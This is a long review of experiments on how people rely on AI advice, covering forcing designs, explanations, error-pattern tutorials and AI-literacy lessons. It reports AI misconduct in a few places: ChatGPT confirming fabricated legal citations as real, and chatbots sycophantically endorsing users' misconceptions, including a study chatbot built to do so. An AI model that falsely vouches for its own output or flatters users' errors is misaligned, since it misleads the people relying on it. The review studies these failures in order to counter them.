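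Measuring faithfulness is difficult even for researchers. The 2026 thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* includes a framework for testing whether existing measures of faithfulness are reliable. Kim and colleagues point out that users have no reliable way to judge faithfulness without access to a model's internals, and that developers struggle too. Users therefore cannot reasonably be expected to judge it by reading a chatbot's replies carefully.

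Many people nevertheless believe these accounts. Before their main experiment, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT while thinking aloud. Nine thought its responses included a somewhat faithful account of how it had reached its answers. The step-by-step layout of its mathematics convinced some, and its sources convinced others. Three participants, all knowledgeable about LLMs, strongly disagreed.

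Sarkar describes a well-known New York court case in which this kind of trust failed. A lawyer who had used ChatGPT for a legal brief tried to verify its citations by asking ChatGPT. It replied that the cases were real and that he could find them in the legal databases Westlaw and LexisNexis, but they did not exist. The lawyer had noticed a possible gap and tried to fill it, as a self-explanation prompt asks users to do, but he used the wrong source.

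An LLM's explanation can still be useful if the user treats it as a suggestion. If a chatbot explains why it left out a renewal clause, a manager can test that reason on another contract. Sarkar proposes that chatbots say they cannot explain their own behaviour, then give arguments for and against the answer. Users often need help judging the answer more than they need an account of the model's calculations. If an AI writes a spreadsheet formula, for example, an explanation of what the formula does will help them find mistakes, whether or not it describes how the AI came up with the formula.

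### Asking a chatbot to check a self-explanation

The manager, who has no expert to give her feedback, could also complete the matrix herself and ask a chatbot to correct it. But LLMs tend to agree with their users, which is known as sycophancy, so the chatbot might approve the false entry.

Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Saboteurs*, tested how a chatbot's sycophancy affects beginners. They asked 24 students to improve two faulty machine-learning models, each with four planted errors. One model, for instance, was trained on data in which one group was ten times as large as the other. Each student used a different chatbot for each model. The highly sycophantic chatbot supported the student's misconceptions and the other corrected them, but the researchers designed both to behave alike when the student's ideas were sound.

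Students answered true-or-false questions about the task before and after using each chatbot. Their misconceptions decreased less with the sycophantic one. They relied on both chatbots to a similar degree overall, but they followed irrelevant or incorrect advice more often with the sycophantic one, and their models performed significantly worse. They rated the two as equally helpful and reliable, and 71% said they noticed no difference.

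The study was small, and Bo and colleagues built one chatbot specifically to agree with mistakes, so the results do not show how often ordinary chatbots do this. A separate LLM with access to the solutions also identified each student's misconceptions and passed them to both chatbots. This gave the less sycophantic chatbot an advantage that most chatbots lack. A commercial chatbot asked to mark the manager's matrix would have no such answer key, so it might agree with her either because it was sycophantic or because it had no better information about how it handles scanned pages.

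The students' failure to notice is the most worrying result for self-explanation. A user who writes a wrong explanation and is praised for it seems to have completed every step, and sees no reason to check again. Asking the chatbot whether it was sure would not help much if it tended to agree with whatever the user seemed to believe.

Wording the request differently might reduce the risk. If the manager asks, "I think you read every page, including scans. Is that right?", she gives the chatbot a belief to agree with. She could instead ask, "What notice period does the schedule on page 82 give?", which avoids this and has an answer she can look up. If the chatbot gives the wrong number or cannot find the page, she learns something about its limits without having to trust its description of them.

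## Prompts that make users think during a decision

If the procurement manager is asked which notice period the schedule on page 82 gives, she has to look at that one contract. She may catch a wrong summary and still believe that the chatbot reads scanned pages. A self-explanation prompt like the Mental Model Matrix is meant to change that belief. Other prompts are meant to help only with the decision in front of her. They use cognitive forcing, an interface step that makes users think before they can accept AI advice, for example by making them write down their own answer before they can see the chatbot's.

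Thinking harder about a case is different from understanding the system. A prompt about each contract has to work every time, and it helps the manager catch only the mistakes she is able to spot. If she knew about the scanned pages, she would know which contracts to check, though she would still have to remember to check them. Nearly all the experiments on these prompts measured how well people decided particular cases, not what they believed about the AI afterwards.

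### Deciding first, waiting and asking for advice

The idea comes from medicine, where doctors use checklists and diagnostic time-outs to interrupt quick judgements. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested it with 199 online participants who received AI advice. Participants had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates in photographed meals with a low-carbohydrate one of similar flavour, choosing both from lists of about ten. A simulated AI suggested replacements and estimated how much each would cut the carbohydrates and how similar it would taste. For a quarter of the meals, the AI misidentified the main source of carbohydrates and suggested replacing a different ingredient.

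The researchers tested three forcing designs:

- **Deciding first:** participants chose without help, then saw the AI's suggestion and could change their answer.
- **Waiting:** participants looked at a message that the AI was processing the image for 30 seconds before the suggestion appeared.
- **Asking:** participants saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button.

Other participants either saw the suggestion and its explanation immediately or worked without AI. The table combines the three forcing designs, as in the main analysis.

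| | No AI | Immediate explanation | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right ingredient to remove, AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong choice of ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |
| Chose the right ingredient to remove, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Got both choices right, all meals | 17% | 35% | 33% |

When people chose which ingredient to remove, the first part of the answer, forcing reduced overreliance from 64% to 48%. On the complete answer, which also included the replacement, overreliance fell only from 30% to 26%, which was not a significant difference. When the AI was wrong, people with forcing still did much worse than people who had no AI.

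Forcing also did not make people more accurate overall. It added 19 percentage points on the quarter of meals where the AI was wrong, but only one point across all meals, so people must have done worse when the AI was right. The averages imply that their accuracy on those meals fell from about 72% to 67%. Per 100 meals, forcing gained roughly five correct answers by reducing overreliance when the AI was wrong, and lost roughly four by increasing underreliance when it was right.

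People also rated the forcing designs as more complex. Their average trust (3.72 out of 5, against 3.91 with an immediate explanation) and their wish to use the system often (3.62 against 3.78) were slightly but not significantly lower. A correlation provides stronger evidence of a trade-off. When the AI was wrong, people did best with the designs they trusted and liked least. A company that chose a design by asking staff which they preferred could easily pick one that helps them less when the AI is wrong.

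*Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI! Hypothesis-driven decision support* (2023) raises a different objection, that forcing designs still explain only the AI's own suggestion. Someone who first chose to remove the rice and then sees the AI's reasons for removing the carrots gets no information about their own choice. The design makes users consider other options but doesn't help them compare those options.

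This experiment measured how participants thought about the case. All the AI's mistakes had the same cause, so participants could in principle have learned that it sometimes overlooked an ingredient on the plate, but the researchers did not test whether they had. Testing this would also have been awkward, because asking people to predict an AI's output may itself be a strong form of cognitive forcing, as Buçinca and colleagues suggest. It makes people attend to the AI, so someone might do well on a prediction task and still not use what they know when they are busy choosing ingredients.

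### Who benefits from having to think

Buçinca and colleagues used four questionnaire items to measure participants' need for cognition, which is how much a person likes effortful thought, and divided them into a high and a low half. When the AI was wrong, cognitive forcing raised the share of completely correct answers from 2% to 11% in the high half and from 3% to 6% in the low half. Only the increase in the high half was statistically significant, and the researchers warn that forcing might mostly help people who already do well.

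The evidence for this is weaker than it seems. Both halves improved by similar amounts at choosing which ingredient to remove (from 8% to 29% and from 9% to 26%). Overreliance on that choice fell by 20 percentage points in the high half and 13 in the low half. The fall in the low half was not statistically significant, but the paper reports no test of whether the two falls differed.

With an immediate explanation, people who liked effortful thought followed the AI's wrong choice 77% of the time, compared with 50% for the others. But both groups chose the right ingredient about equally rarely, because the second group made more mistakes of its own.

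Some explanations may even be more persuasive to people who enjoy thinking. *The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all* (Cau and Spano, 2025) reanalysed two experiments on loan and job applications, looking at 133 decisions in which the AI was both wrong and unsure. Explanations of the individual case made people with a low need for cognition less likely to copy the AI than general rules did, but the opposite was true for people with a high need for cognition (p = .041). The paper's overreliance percentages are hard to reconcile with its regression table, so only the direction of the result is useful. The experiments compared kinds of explanation and did not test forcing. Still, they are a reason not to assume that people who enjoy thinking are safe from a bad explanation, since they may think carefully about the reasons on the screen and find them convincing.

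### Questions and partial explanations

A forcing step can also be part of the explanation. In *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me* (2023), Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues had 204 people judge whether statements on socially divisive subjects were logically valid. An AI gave some people a causal explanation of its verdict, others a question, and the rest no feedback.

Microsoft's design guidance page *AI-framed questioning* shows one of the questions. The statement is that government action cannot bring about equality of opportunity, and the reason given is that a British equality bill from 2010 was eventually repealed. The AI asks whether the failure of one bill means that other government actions would fail too. A causal explanation of the same flaw might read, "This argument is invalid because one failed bill does not show that every government measure would fail." The question contains the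 same information, but the reader has to draw the conclusion.

People who got questions recognised flawed statements significantly more often than people who got causal explanations or no feedback. MIT Media Lab's project page, *AI Systems that Use Questioning to Improve Critical Thinking*, adds that questions increased people's wish to check information against other sources. The page calls the questions "AI-supported self-explanations", which is fair in that users complete the reasoning themselves, although they explain the argument presented to them rather than the AI.

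The AI in this experiment was always correct, so nobody could over-rely on it. Its questions also reflected its judgement of each argument. If it had mistaken a sound argument for a flawed one, a leading question might have led people to abandon a correct answer. People could also catch more flawed statements by becoming suspicious of every argument, so it matters whether they still recognise sound ones. Microsoft presents the format as a promising way to reduce overreliance but warns that such measures can backfire and advises developers to test them on their own users.

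Another approach is to leave out part of the explanation. De Jong, Paananen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*. In one experiment, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network, and in the other, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar. The AI suggested a solution with a full explanation, a partial one or none. Partial explanations reduced overreliance on wrong suggestions, though results varied with people's need for cognition and the difficulty of the task.

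This seems to conflict with the maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, in which showing the AI's complete path reduced overreliance. But a wrong path through a maze visibly crosses a wall, while a wrong path through a network may look good because its only fault is that a shorter one exists. Leaving out part of a network path might push people to look for alternatives instead of accepting the one they see. If this is right, designers should show the whole explanation when it would expose an error, and leave part of it out when it would only make the answer look finished.

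Bo and colleagues, who also ran the experiment on sycophantic chatbots, compared three changes to an LLM's advice in a study of 400 people, who worked on LSAT logic problems and numerical estimates. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) lists the changes as a disclaimer, highlighting, and an "implicit answer", in which the advice supports an answer without stating it. An implicit answer resembles Danry's questions because the user still has to draw the conclusion.

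The changes reduced overreliance in some settings but generally did not improve appropriate reliance. This can happen when people follow less advice overall, both correct and incorrect. Bo and colleagues measured reliance on particular answers, so their results do not show whether participants better understood which problems LLMs get wrong.

### Six designs for a diabetes adviser

*Engaging with AI* (Chen, Luo and Sra, 2025) compared six designs in an experiment on planning meals for people with diabetes. The 108 participants, only 18 per design, answered each of 20 questions three times: alone, with the AI's suggestion, and with the suggestion plus one of the designs. The designs were a text explanation, a visual explanation, the AI's confidence in its answer, a request for the user's own confidence, questions from the AI, and a chart of how well the user and the AI had done so far.

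Participants in this experiment answered before seeing the AI's suggestion, but that alone did not protect them from wrong advice. In 203 cases, their first answer was right and the AI was wrong. They switched to a wrong answer in 94 of these (46%) and kept the right one in the rest, a relative self-reliance of about 54%. In another 481 cases, their first answer was wrong and the AI was right. They corrected themselves in 200 of these, a relative AI reliance of about 42%. They were therefore slightly more likely to give up a right answer after a wrong suggestion than to correct a wrong answer after a right one.

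It is less clear which of the six designs helped. In their abstract, Chen and colleagues say that the AI's confidence, text explanations and performance charts improved accuracy. In their results, the improvement was significant for the AI's confidence (p = .004) and visual explanations (p = .018), but only borderline for performance charts (p = .092). Only the AI's confidence was both named in the abstract and significant in the results.

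The two designs that required the most from users, questions from the AI (p = .302) and requests for the user's own confidence (p = .674), did not significantly improve accuracy. With 18 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a real benefit, so this is weak evidence against questions. Still, the best-supported design gave people information about the system, by telling them how sure the AI was of each answer, and did not make them reason about diabetes. Chen and colleagues measured accuracy and people's opinions of the AI, but not whether anyone learned to anticipate its mistakes.

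### Why deciding first can backfire

Making people decide before they see the AI's answer is the simplest forcing design, and the evidence on it conflicts. In *Not All Trust is the Same*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026) asked 300 people to predict whether university students would graduate or drop out, using data such as grades, exams passed and tuition debt. A simulated AI gave a prediction for each of 15 students and was wrong about four. Half of the participants saw the AI's prediction straight away, and the other half made their own first. Some people in each half also saw the three facts that best supported the AI's prediction.

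Deciding first significantly increased overreliance (p = .001). The odds of accepting a wrong prediction were about 1.6 times as high. For example, if 40% of people would otherwise have accepted one, about 51% would do so after deciding first. The increase occurred with and without explanations. The abstract reports the result more mildly, saying there was no evidence that deciding first reduces overreliance.

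The 2021 and 2026 experiments differed in several ways that could matter.

| | Buçinca and colleagues | Spillner and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to choose from | About ten ingredients to remove, then about ten replacements | Two: graduate or drop out |
| Accuracy without AI | 42% on the ingredient to remove | 67% |
| AI's accuracy | 75% | 73% |
| AI's mistakes | Missed an ingredient visible in the photograph | Cases picked at random |
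| Forcing designs | Three, analysed together | Deciding first only |

The last row weakens the conflict. Buçinca and colleagues' clear result is that their three designs, taken together, reduced overreliance. They found no significant differences between the designs, but that does not show that each one worked, and deciding first may have contributed less than the other two.

The AI's mistakes were also easier to catch in the food experiment. A participant who had noticed a heap of rice could see that the AI had overlooked it, but a wrong prediction about a student had no such visible sign. Spillner and colleagues admit that their explanations could not reveal any systematic weakness, because the AI had none. Each explanation listed the facts that fitted the prediction, whether the prediction was right or wrong, so even a careful reader would have found support for a mistake.

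With only two possible answers, people who are wrong on their own will always agree with a wrong AI. In the food task, a person's mistake would match the AI's less often. Deciding first cannot help someone whose first answer is the same as the AI's wrong one, and it may do harm by making the AI's answer look like independent confirmation. This could happen to the procurement manager if she looks up the notice clause in the main text before reading the chatbot's summary, because both would give 30 days. She would have thought about the case and become surer of a wrong answer, since neither her search nor the summary covered the schedule.

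That would account for some of the increase, but Spillner and colleagues think people who had already spent time on a case were also more open to the AI's suggestion afterwards. An earlier paper by Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), gives some reason to doubt this. It apparently uses some of the same data, and among people who all decided first, those who took longer over their first answer were less likely to abandon it. The two findings do not strictly contradict each other, because only the newer one compares people who decided first with people who did not. But the increase remains unexplained, and with only four wrong predictions, it could be partly due to the particular students.

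Other results support deciding first. Spillner and colleagues cite a study by Fogliato and colleagues in which veterinary radiologists who decided first agreed with the AI less often, and one by Green and Chen in which deciding first improved decisions. Neither result by itself shows that people became better at telling good advice from bad. Deciding first probably helps people who know something the AI has missed and can recognise that it matters. It is of little use to people who lack that knowledge, and it may mislead those who share the AI's mistake.

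### Why users skip prompts and explanations

A prompt cannot help if people click past it. Spillner and colleagues (2025) hid an instruction inside one of the AI's explanations, telling participants to choose the answer that went against the AI's suggestion. Of those who saw it, 87% did not follow it.

This probably exaggerates how few people read explanations. The instruction was to give the wrong answer to the easiest case in the set, and some people may have read it and decided to answer correctly anyway. The researchers also say they hid the instruction too well. But the timings also suggest that participants often didn't read the explanations, since in 44.8% of cases they spent less than five seconds on the AI's suggestion and explanation.

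In every case with the hidden instruction, the AI agreed with the participant's first answer. Across the experiment, people spent about half as long on the AI's suggestion when it agreed with them as when it did not. This is sensible most of the time, because agreement usually means both are right. But it also means people look least carefully when they and the AI have made the same mistake, as with the 30-day notice period.

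Getting people to spend longer on the AI's suggestion is not enough either. Participants spent about four times as long on it when it came with a text explanation as when it did not. But participants with no previous experience of AI who saw text explanations followed wrong suggestions almost as often as right ones. When the AI was wrong, 73.3% abandoned a correct answer, and when it was right, 76.7% abandoned a wrong one.

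People often do not ask chatbots follow-up questions, even though doing so is easy. De Jong (2026), in *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement*, notes that most participants in Fernandes and colleagues' experiments with law school problems sent the LLM only a single prompt. A chatbot that asks the questions itself might do better, but the evidence so far is not encouraging. In the diabetes experiment, questions from the AI produced only a borderline increase in engagement (p = .058), while showing the AI's confidence produced a clear one (p = .001).

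A general warning requires even less of people and seems to achieve little. Blanchard and colleagues describe a study by Kıyak and colleagues in which the notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not change how much medical students followed ChatGPT's diagnostic advice. Warnings about where a particular system tends to fail look more promising, although they are closer to teaching people about the system than to making them think.

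Blanchard and colleagues also point out that most studies measure whether people relied on an answer, and few measure whether they doubted it or tried to check it. This makes it hard to know why a prompt fails. The lawyer with the fake citations might ignore a prompt, read it and see no reason for doubt, or doubt the citations and ask ChatGPT whether the cases are real, as the New York lawyer did. A more noticeable prompt would help only if he had been ignoring it.

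People's willingness to think also depends on the task. De Jong and colleagues found that participants engaged with partial explanations when they felt able to solve the problem themselves, and otherwise relied on the AI. This fits the argument that people weigh the effort of checking against what they expect to gain. A prompt may therefore help least those who find the task too hard, who are also the least able to notice an error without help.

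### Whether prompts wear off

Prompts may also stop working once people get used to them. De Jong suggests that users could learn to answer a repeated prompt without thinking, much as people learn to dismiss repeated alerts. The procurement manager might think hard the first time the chatbot asks for her own answer, but type "30 days" without looking by the fiftieth contract. De Jong bases this hypothesis on research into warnings. Most experiments on reflection prompts last a single session, which is too short to test it.

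A single session could also underestimate a prompt's effect, because people might find it awkward at first and later make a habit of checking. De Jong worries that they would instead come to depend on the prompt and reflect only when it appeared. A useful trial would run for months, include some cases with known errors, and remove the prompt at the end to see whether people still catch the errors. It would also have to take place under normal time pressure, because a participant paid for 15 minutes of attention has less reason to rush than an employee with 80 contracts to review.

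Showing a prompt rarely can help keep users from learning to ignore it. Buçinca and colleagues propose using forcing only in the small share of cases where it is likely to improve the decision, and suggest that the AI's uncertainty could help identify them. That would miss mistakes the AI is confident about, but a developer who knows of a specific weakness can show the prompt when that weakness is relevant. The contract chatbot could show no prompt for typed contracts and, when a file contains scans, ask: "I can't read pages 81 to 83. Do they change the notice period?" The manager would have to look at the schedule before accepting the summary, and she would also learn about a real limitation of the chatbot.

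## Training users before they rely on an AI system

The procurement manager would learn about the contract chatbot's weakness with scans from its question about pages 81 to 83, when she needed to know. Her company could also teach her about the weakness before she first uses the chatbot to summarise a contract. She would then have to remember the lesson and recognise the contracts it applies to, but a developer would not have to build the right prompt.

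In an early test of such a lesson in 2012, Todd Kulesza, Simone Stumpf and two colleagues gave people a short tutorial on how a music recommender chose its songs. People quickly formed sound mental models of its reasoning, and those whose models improved most were significantly more likely to get it working to their satisfaction. That link is only a correlation, since attentive people may have both learned more and given the program more careful feedback.

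Those listeners could use what they had learned to adjust the recommender, but the procurement manager can't adjust her chatbot. She has to decide when to believe it, and knowing how a system works may help less with that decision. In the cover-letter experiment by Rismani and colleagues, people who learned how the writing assistant worked made more mistakes.

### Rule cards and practice with feedback

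A cognitive tutorial teaches what a system tends to do, including where it fails. Linja (2023), in *Explicit Rule Learning*, describes several forms it can take, among them worked scenarios, cheat sheets and the Mental Model Matrix. Her own version teaches rules, in four steps:

1. **Finding the rules.** The trainer looks for patterns in the system's behaviour and keeps those that are common or dangerous.
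2. **The rule card.** One page states a rule in "if … then" form. It shows cases where the rule applies and cases where it does not, and says how often it holds.
3. **Practice with feedback.** Learners predict what the system will do with new cases. After each answer they find out whether they were right, which rule applied and why.
4. **The test.** Learners make more predictions without feedback, which shows whether the training worked.

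A card for the contract chatbot might say, "If a contract has scanned pages, the summary will leave out the terms on them." Below that, the card would show two versions of a contract, one with a scanned schedule and one with the schedule typed out. In the practice step, the procurement manager would look at another contract and predict which notice period the summary will give.

Linja tested the method in four studies of 45 to 58 students each. The students had to predict how a simple classifier would read each of a set of handwritten digits. Half of the digits were ones it misread, so guessing would score about 50%. The table gives the share of correct predictions after each kind of training.

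| Study | No training | Examples only | Card only | Practice only | Card and practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 51–56% | – | – | – |
| 2 | 65% | 69% | – | 73% | 73% |
| 3 | 73% | 81% | – | 87% | 92% |
| 4 | 74% | – | 85% | 88% | 91% |

In the first study, students scored 51% after seeing only digits that the classifier had read correctly, and 55% or 56% when the examples included errors. Rules worked better than examples in both studies that compared them. The evidence is less clear on whether the card adds anything to practice, since the two together did better than practice alone in the third study but not significantly better in the fourth.

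The scores above 90% probably overstate how well the method works. One rule was that the classifier labels a zero as a six if the circle has a gap. Linja checked this on 200 zeros. The classifier labeled 78 of the 100 with a gap as sixes and 60 of the 100 closed ones as zeros. Someone who always followed the rule would have predicted 138 of the 200 labels correctly, or 69%. For the later studies, Linja kept only test images that conformed to the rules and to which exactly one rule applied. Even untrained students scored higher on these tests than on the earlier ones. An ordinary user's cases are not filtered this way, so the same training would probably help less.

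A fifth study used Tesla's Full Self-Driving system, which steers the car while a human driver supervises, instead of digits. Nobody outside the company could calculate how often the system made each mistake, so Linja took the rules from 273 statements drivers posted on social media in the six weeks after the system's wide release in 2021. One rule was that the car tends to drive down the middle of residential roads with no painted lanes. The card showed a green, yellow or red traffic light instead of a percentage.

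The 47 students in this study each learned two of four rules and then watched 12 videos that froze at a critical moment. They predicted the car's next move significantly better when they had learned the relevant rule. Their average trust in the automation fell from 3.07 before the training to 2.87 after it and 2.70 after the test.

All five studies measured prediction. The Tesla test told students to write what the car would do, not what they would do as its driver. A driver who expects the car to drift into the middle still has to watch the road and take the wheel in time.

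### Telling users about weak spots case by case

Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) tested how a simpler lesson affects decisions made with an AI's advice in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*. The lesson was a "behaviour description", which tells users how the AI performs on one type of case, for example that it is 20% accurate on reviews like this one. The 225 participants worked without AI, with AI advice alone, or with both advice and descriptions.

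Each person judged 30 cases in one of three tasks. The simulated AI was right on 19 of 20 ordinary cases, but on only two of five cases of one difficult type and one of five of another. The descriptions appeared beside those ten difficult cases, so participants didn't have to remember them or work out which one applied. This made their task easier than it would be after most training.

- **Fake hotel reviews.** The AI did badly on very short reviews and on those with more than three exclamation marks. People with descriptions were significantly more accurate than people without AI, but not because they did better on the difficult reviews. Their advantage came from the ordinary ones.
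- **Satellite images.** The descriptions made no significant difference. People were about 90% accurate without any help and could see most of the AI's errors for themselves.
- **Birds.** People with descriptions were again more accurate than people without AI. The AI confused two kinds of woodpecker, and people who saw only its advice did worse on these than people working alone. Adding the descriptions removed that harm.

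The evidence that descriptions help more than AI advice alone is weaker than these results suggest. Overall accuracy differed significantly only between people who had descriptions and people who had no AI. The woodpeckers are the clearest case of descriptions helping people who already had the advice.

The hotel review task shows how hard it can be to act on accurate information about an AI. A review is either genuine or fake, so when the AI is right only 20% of the time, the best response is to do the opposite of what it recommends. Someone who followed the AI on ordinary reviews and reversed it on the difficult ones would have been right on 26 of 30. Someone who always followed it would have been right on 22, and participants on average did worse than that. Cabrera and colleagues think people may not have known what to do once they knew the AI was probably wrong. In the woodpecker task,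 participants could look at the bird to work out the answer themselves.

### Teaching people where an LLM fails

An LLM answers questions on almost any subject, so a trainer can't easily list its weaknesses by hand. Mozannar and colleagues (2023) tried to automate this. Their software looked for groups of cases that an AI handled badly, an LLM described each group in a sentence, and users learned the descriptions. The training made people more accurate at classifying images with an AI's help, but not at answering questions from MMLU (a multiple-choice test covering dozens of school and university subjects) with help from GPT-3.5-turbo, an early ChatGPT model.

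Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, looked for the reason. The model's errors might have had no pattern worth teaching, the software might have described the patterns badly, or people might have learned the patterns but not shown it in their final answers.

#### Whether there are patterns to teach

A failure pattern is worth teaching if it accounts for many of the errors and if the AI is often wrong when the pattern occurs. Stringham and colleagues measure these with two ratios:

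coverage = errors in the group ÷ all the AI's errors

error ratio = errors in the group ÷ correct answers in the group

Suppose the contract chatbot summarises 200 contracts and gets 40 wrong. Thirty of the contracts have a scanned schedule, and it gets 24 of these wrong and six right. The pattern "has a scanned schedule" has a coverage of 60% and an error ratio of 4. Suppose also that 100 of the contracts are long, and that it gets 30 of these wrong. The pattern "is a long contract" has a higher coverage of 75% but an error ratio of only 0.43. A manager who used it to decide which summaries to check would check 70 correct ones.

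The researchers considered a pattern worth teaching if its error ratio was at least 0.5, meaning the AI was wrong at least one time in three. They then grouped test questions by their existing labels, such as school subject.

| Questions | Model | Patterns worth teaching | Share of errors covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU mathematics | GPT-3.5-turbo | 5 | 100% |
| MMLU health | GPT-3.5-turbo | 2 | 36.7% |
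| School mathematics (MathCAMPS) | GPT-3.5-turbo | 5 | 37.6% |
| School mathematics (MathCAMPS) | GPT-4o | 1 | 11.2% |

Patterns existed, so a lack of them does not explain the earlier failure. However, the results in the table suggest that a lesson may have limited benefit. For MMLU mathematics, every subject passed the threshold, so the lesson is just not to use the model for maths. For GPT-4o, the better model, the single pattern left almost 89% of the errors unexplained, and some of those may not be learnable.

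The lesson was also blunt, because it turned each pattern into an instruction not to use the LLM for that type of question. At an error ratio of 0.5, the LLM is still right two times out of three. A user who would get half of these questions right alone would lose about 17 correct answers in 100 by following the instruction. The researchers say the threshold should depend on the stakes, and a lower one may make sense in medicine. It should presumably also depend on how well users do without the AI.

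#### Whether software can find them

The researchers then tested whether software could find the patterns they already knew to be true. They compared four methods on seven combinations of model and question set. In the simplest, they gave GPT-4o all the questions a model had got wrong and asked what the questions had in common. The method from the 2023 study grouped similar questions and then had an LLM describe each group. Another LLM rated how well the descriptions captured each known pattern, from 1 (no match) to 5 (perfect). Its ratings closely matched a human's.

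In their basic versions, the simple method scored about 3.6 on average and the 2023 method about 2.9. A description that scored 4 was usually detailed enough to teach, while one that scored 3 often left out something important and could mislead. For errors in abstract algebra, for example, the 2023 method produced the description "complex mathematical problem-solving and logical reasoning", which would fit much of the test. The simple method's description included field extensions and eigenvectors.

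These scores measure only how well a method found the known patterns. They don't penalize false patterns, so a method could score well and still give users several wrong rules along with the right ones.

#### What changes when the measure is prediction

Mozannar and colleagues measured team accuracy, the share of questions that people answered correctly with the AI's help. Stringham and colleagues object that a person may see that the LLM is likely to be wrong and still not know the answer. They repeated the study with the original descriptions but asked people only whether they would use the AI for each question, would not use it, or were uncertain.

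Twenty people, mostly doctoral students and their friends, judged 20 questions, learned the descriptions with practice and feedback, and judged the same questions again. The lesson had previously seemed useless, but this time 18 of them improved. The average gain was large (*d* = 0.88, p = .0009), at 11 percentage points for people with graduate-level training in computer science and 20 points for the others.

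The gain was very uneven, as a selection of the results shows.

| Type of question | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Global facts | 13% | 87% |
| Elementary mathematics | 60% | 92% |
| No description applied | 0% | 63% |
| School computer science | 33% | 33% |
| Machine learning | 50% | 8% |
| Moral scenarios | 64% | 12% |

The third row weakens the main result. On these questions, people apparently had to recognise that none of the descriptions applied, which nobody could do before reading them. If five of the 20 questions were of this kind, as the study's design implies, they alone would add about 16 points to the average score, which is most or all of the gain. The study also had no group that judged the questions twice without the lesson. It shows that people can learn and apply such descriptions, but is much weaker evidence that they became better at spotting the LLM's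 errors.

The last two rows show that teaching can make predictions worse. None of the descriptions mentioned moral scenarios, but one said that the LLM did well on questions about sociology. People seem to have applied that description to moral questions, on which the LLM often failed. Before the lesson, they expected it to fail on 16 of these, and afterwards on only three. With machine learning, they seem to have made the opposite mistake, applying a warning about mathematics to questions the LLM could answer. Learners also overgeneralise rules they work out for themselves, but here the trainers supplied the rule.

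The user study suggests that the earlier teaching fell short more because of the measure used than because of the poor descriptions, since people learned from those same descriptions. Predicting errors shows what is in a person's mental model, but team accuracy is still closer to what an employer wants to know.

Users can recognise that an AI system's suggestion is wrong and still fail to find the right answer. In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (Puppart and Aru, 2025), 36 Estonian school students solved maths puzzles with suggestions from ChatGPT. They rejected a wrong suggestion 69 times, but found the right answer in only 22 of those cases. Teaching users how an AI system fails helps more when they have another way to get the answer, as a lawyer does who can look up the cases it cites.

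### General lessons about LLMs

Half of the students in the Estonian experiment first read a text explaining that ChatGPT predicts the next piece of text, what its limitations are and how to use it well. They spent an average of 4.3 minutes on it. The other half read only a general introduction. Each student then saw eight suggestions from ChatGPT, four of them wrong.

| | General introduction | Full text |
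|---|---|---|
| Accepted wrong suggestions | 55.9% | 48.7% |
| Accepted right suggestions | 80.9% | 63.2% |

The fall in overreliance was not statistically significant, but the rise in underreliance was (p = .025). Students who had read the full text were also worse at telling right suggestions from wrong ones. They accepted the right ones 14.5 percentage points more often than the wrong ones, compared with 25 points in the other group. These figures are rough because there were so few students, but they are consistent with the text having taught students to doubt ChatGPT without teaching them when to. The students felt better informed about how ChatGPT works and how to use it, but not significantly better informed about its limitations.

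A short text can help users rely on an AI system more appropriately. Puppart and Aru cite an experiment by Chiang and Yin in which a brief warning that an AI did worse on unfamiliar data reduced overreliance. In another experiment, by Morrill and Noetel, a five-minute text reduced both overreliance and underreliance. Chiang and Yin's warning may have helped because it told people about a particular weakness.

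Videos can change what people believe about LLMs without changing their behavior much. For *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2026), Chen, Kim and colleagues made three videos, each under five minutes long, that presented LLMs as machines, tools or companions. In a first study of 470 people, those who saw the companion video credited LLMs with more mental capacities, such as having intentions, than those who saw another video or none. The result was the same with 604 new participants nine months later, in August 2025.

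The second group also answered eight factual questions with help from Theta, the fictional LLM that Kim and colleagues used in their study of explanations. Participants agreed with Theta's answer 74% to 77% of the time whichever video they had watched, and the differences were not significant. A belief can evidently change a good deal without affecting reliance, perhaps because people cannot infer from whether an LLM has intentions whether it will get a particular fact right.

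The machine video did have one effect on behaviour. People who had seen it agreed with Theta 57% of the time when its explanation contradicted itself, compared with 62% for participants as a whole. Such suspicion might be healthy outside the laboratory, but it would not be expected to raise scores in this study, because Chen and colleagues had made contradictory answers right as often as consistent ones.

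Changed intentions are also weaker evidence than changed reliance. In *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically about asking ChatGPT health questions?*, Ayre, Taba and colleagues analysed answers from 592 Australian adults in a trial of a short animation and a set of images. Both made people less inclined to ask ChatGPT about higher-risk health problems, without affecting their plans for lower-risk ones. A trainer would want this kind of selectivity, but the trial measured what people said they would do about imagined problems.

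### Practising checks

*Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-hour workshop at a French school. Students aged 13 to 15 learned how LLMs produce text and why they make mistakes. In small groups, they then followed a routine of predicting whether a prompt would get a good answer, trying it, judging the answer, and revising the prompt or asking again.

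Two days later, 116 students, of whom 76 had attended and 40 had not, solved six science problems with an LLM. Each problem came with a suggested prompt. Half of these prompts left out information that the LLM needed, but nobody told the students this.

| | No workshop | Workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted an incomplete prompt | 66.7% | 51.5% |
| Accepted a complete prompt | 79.2% | 74.4% |
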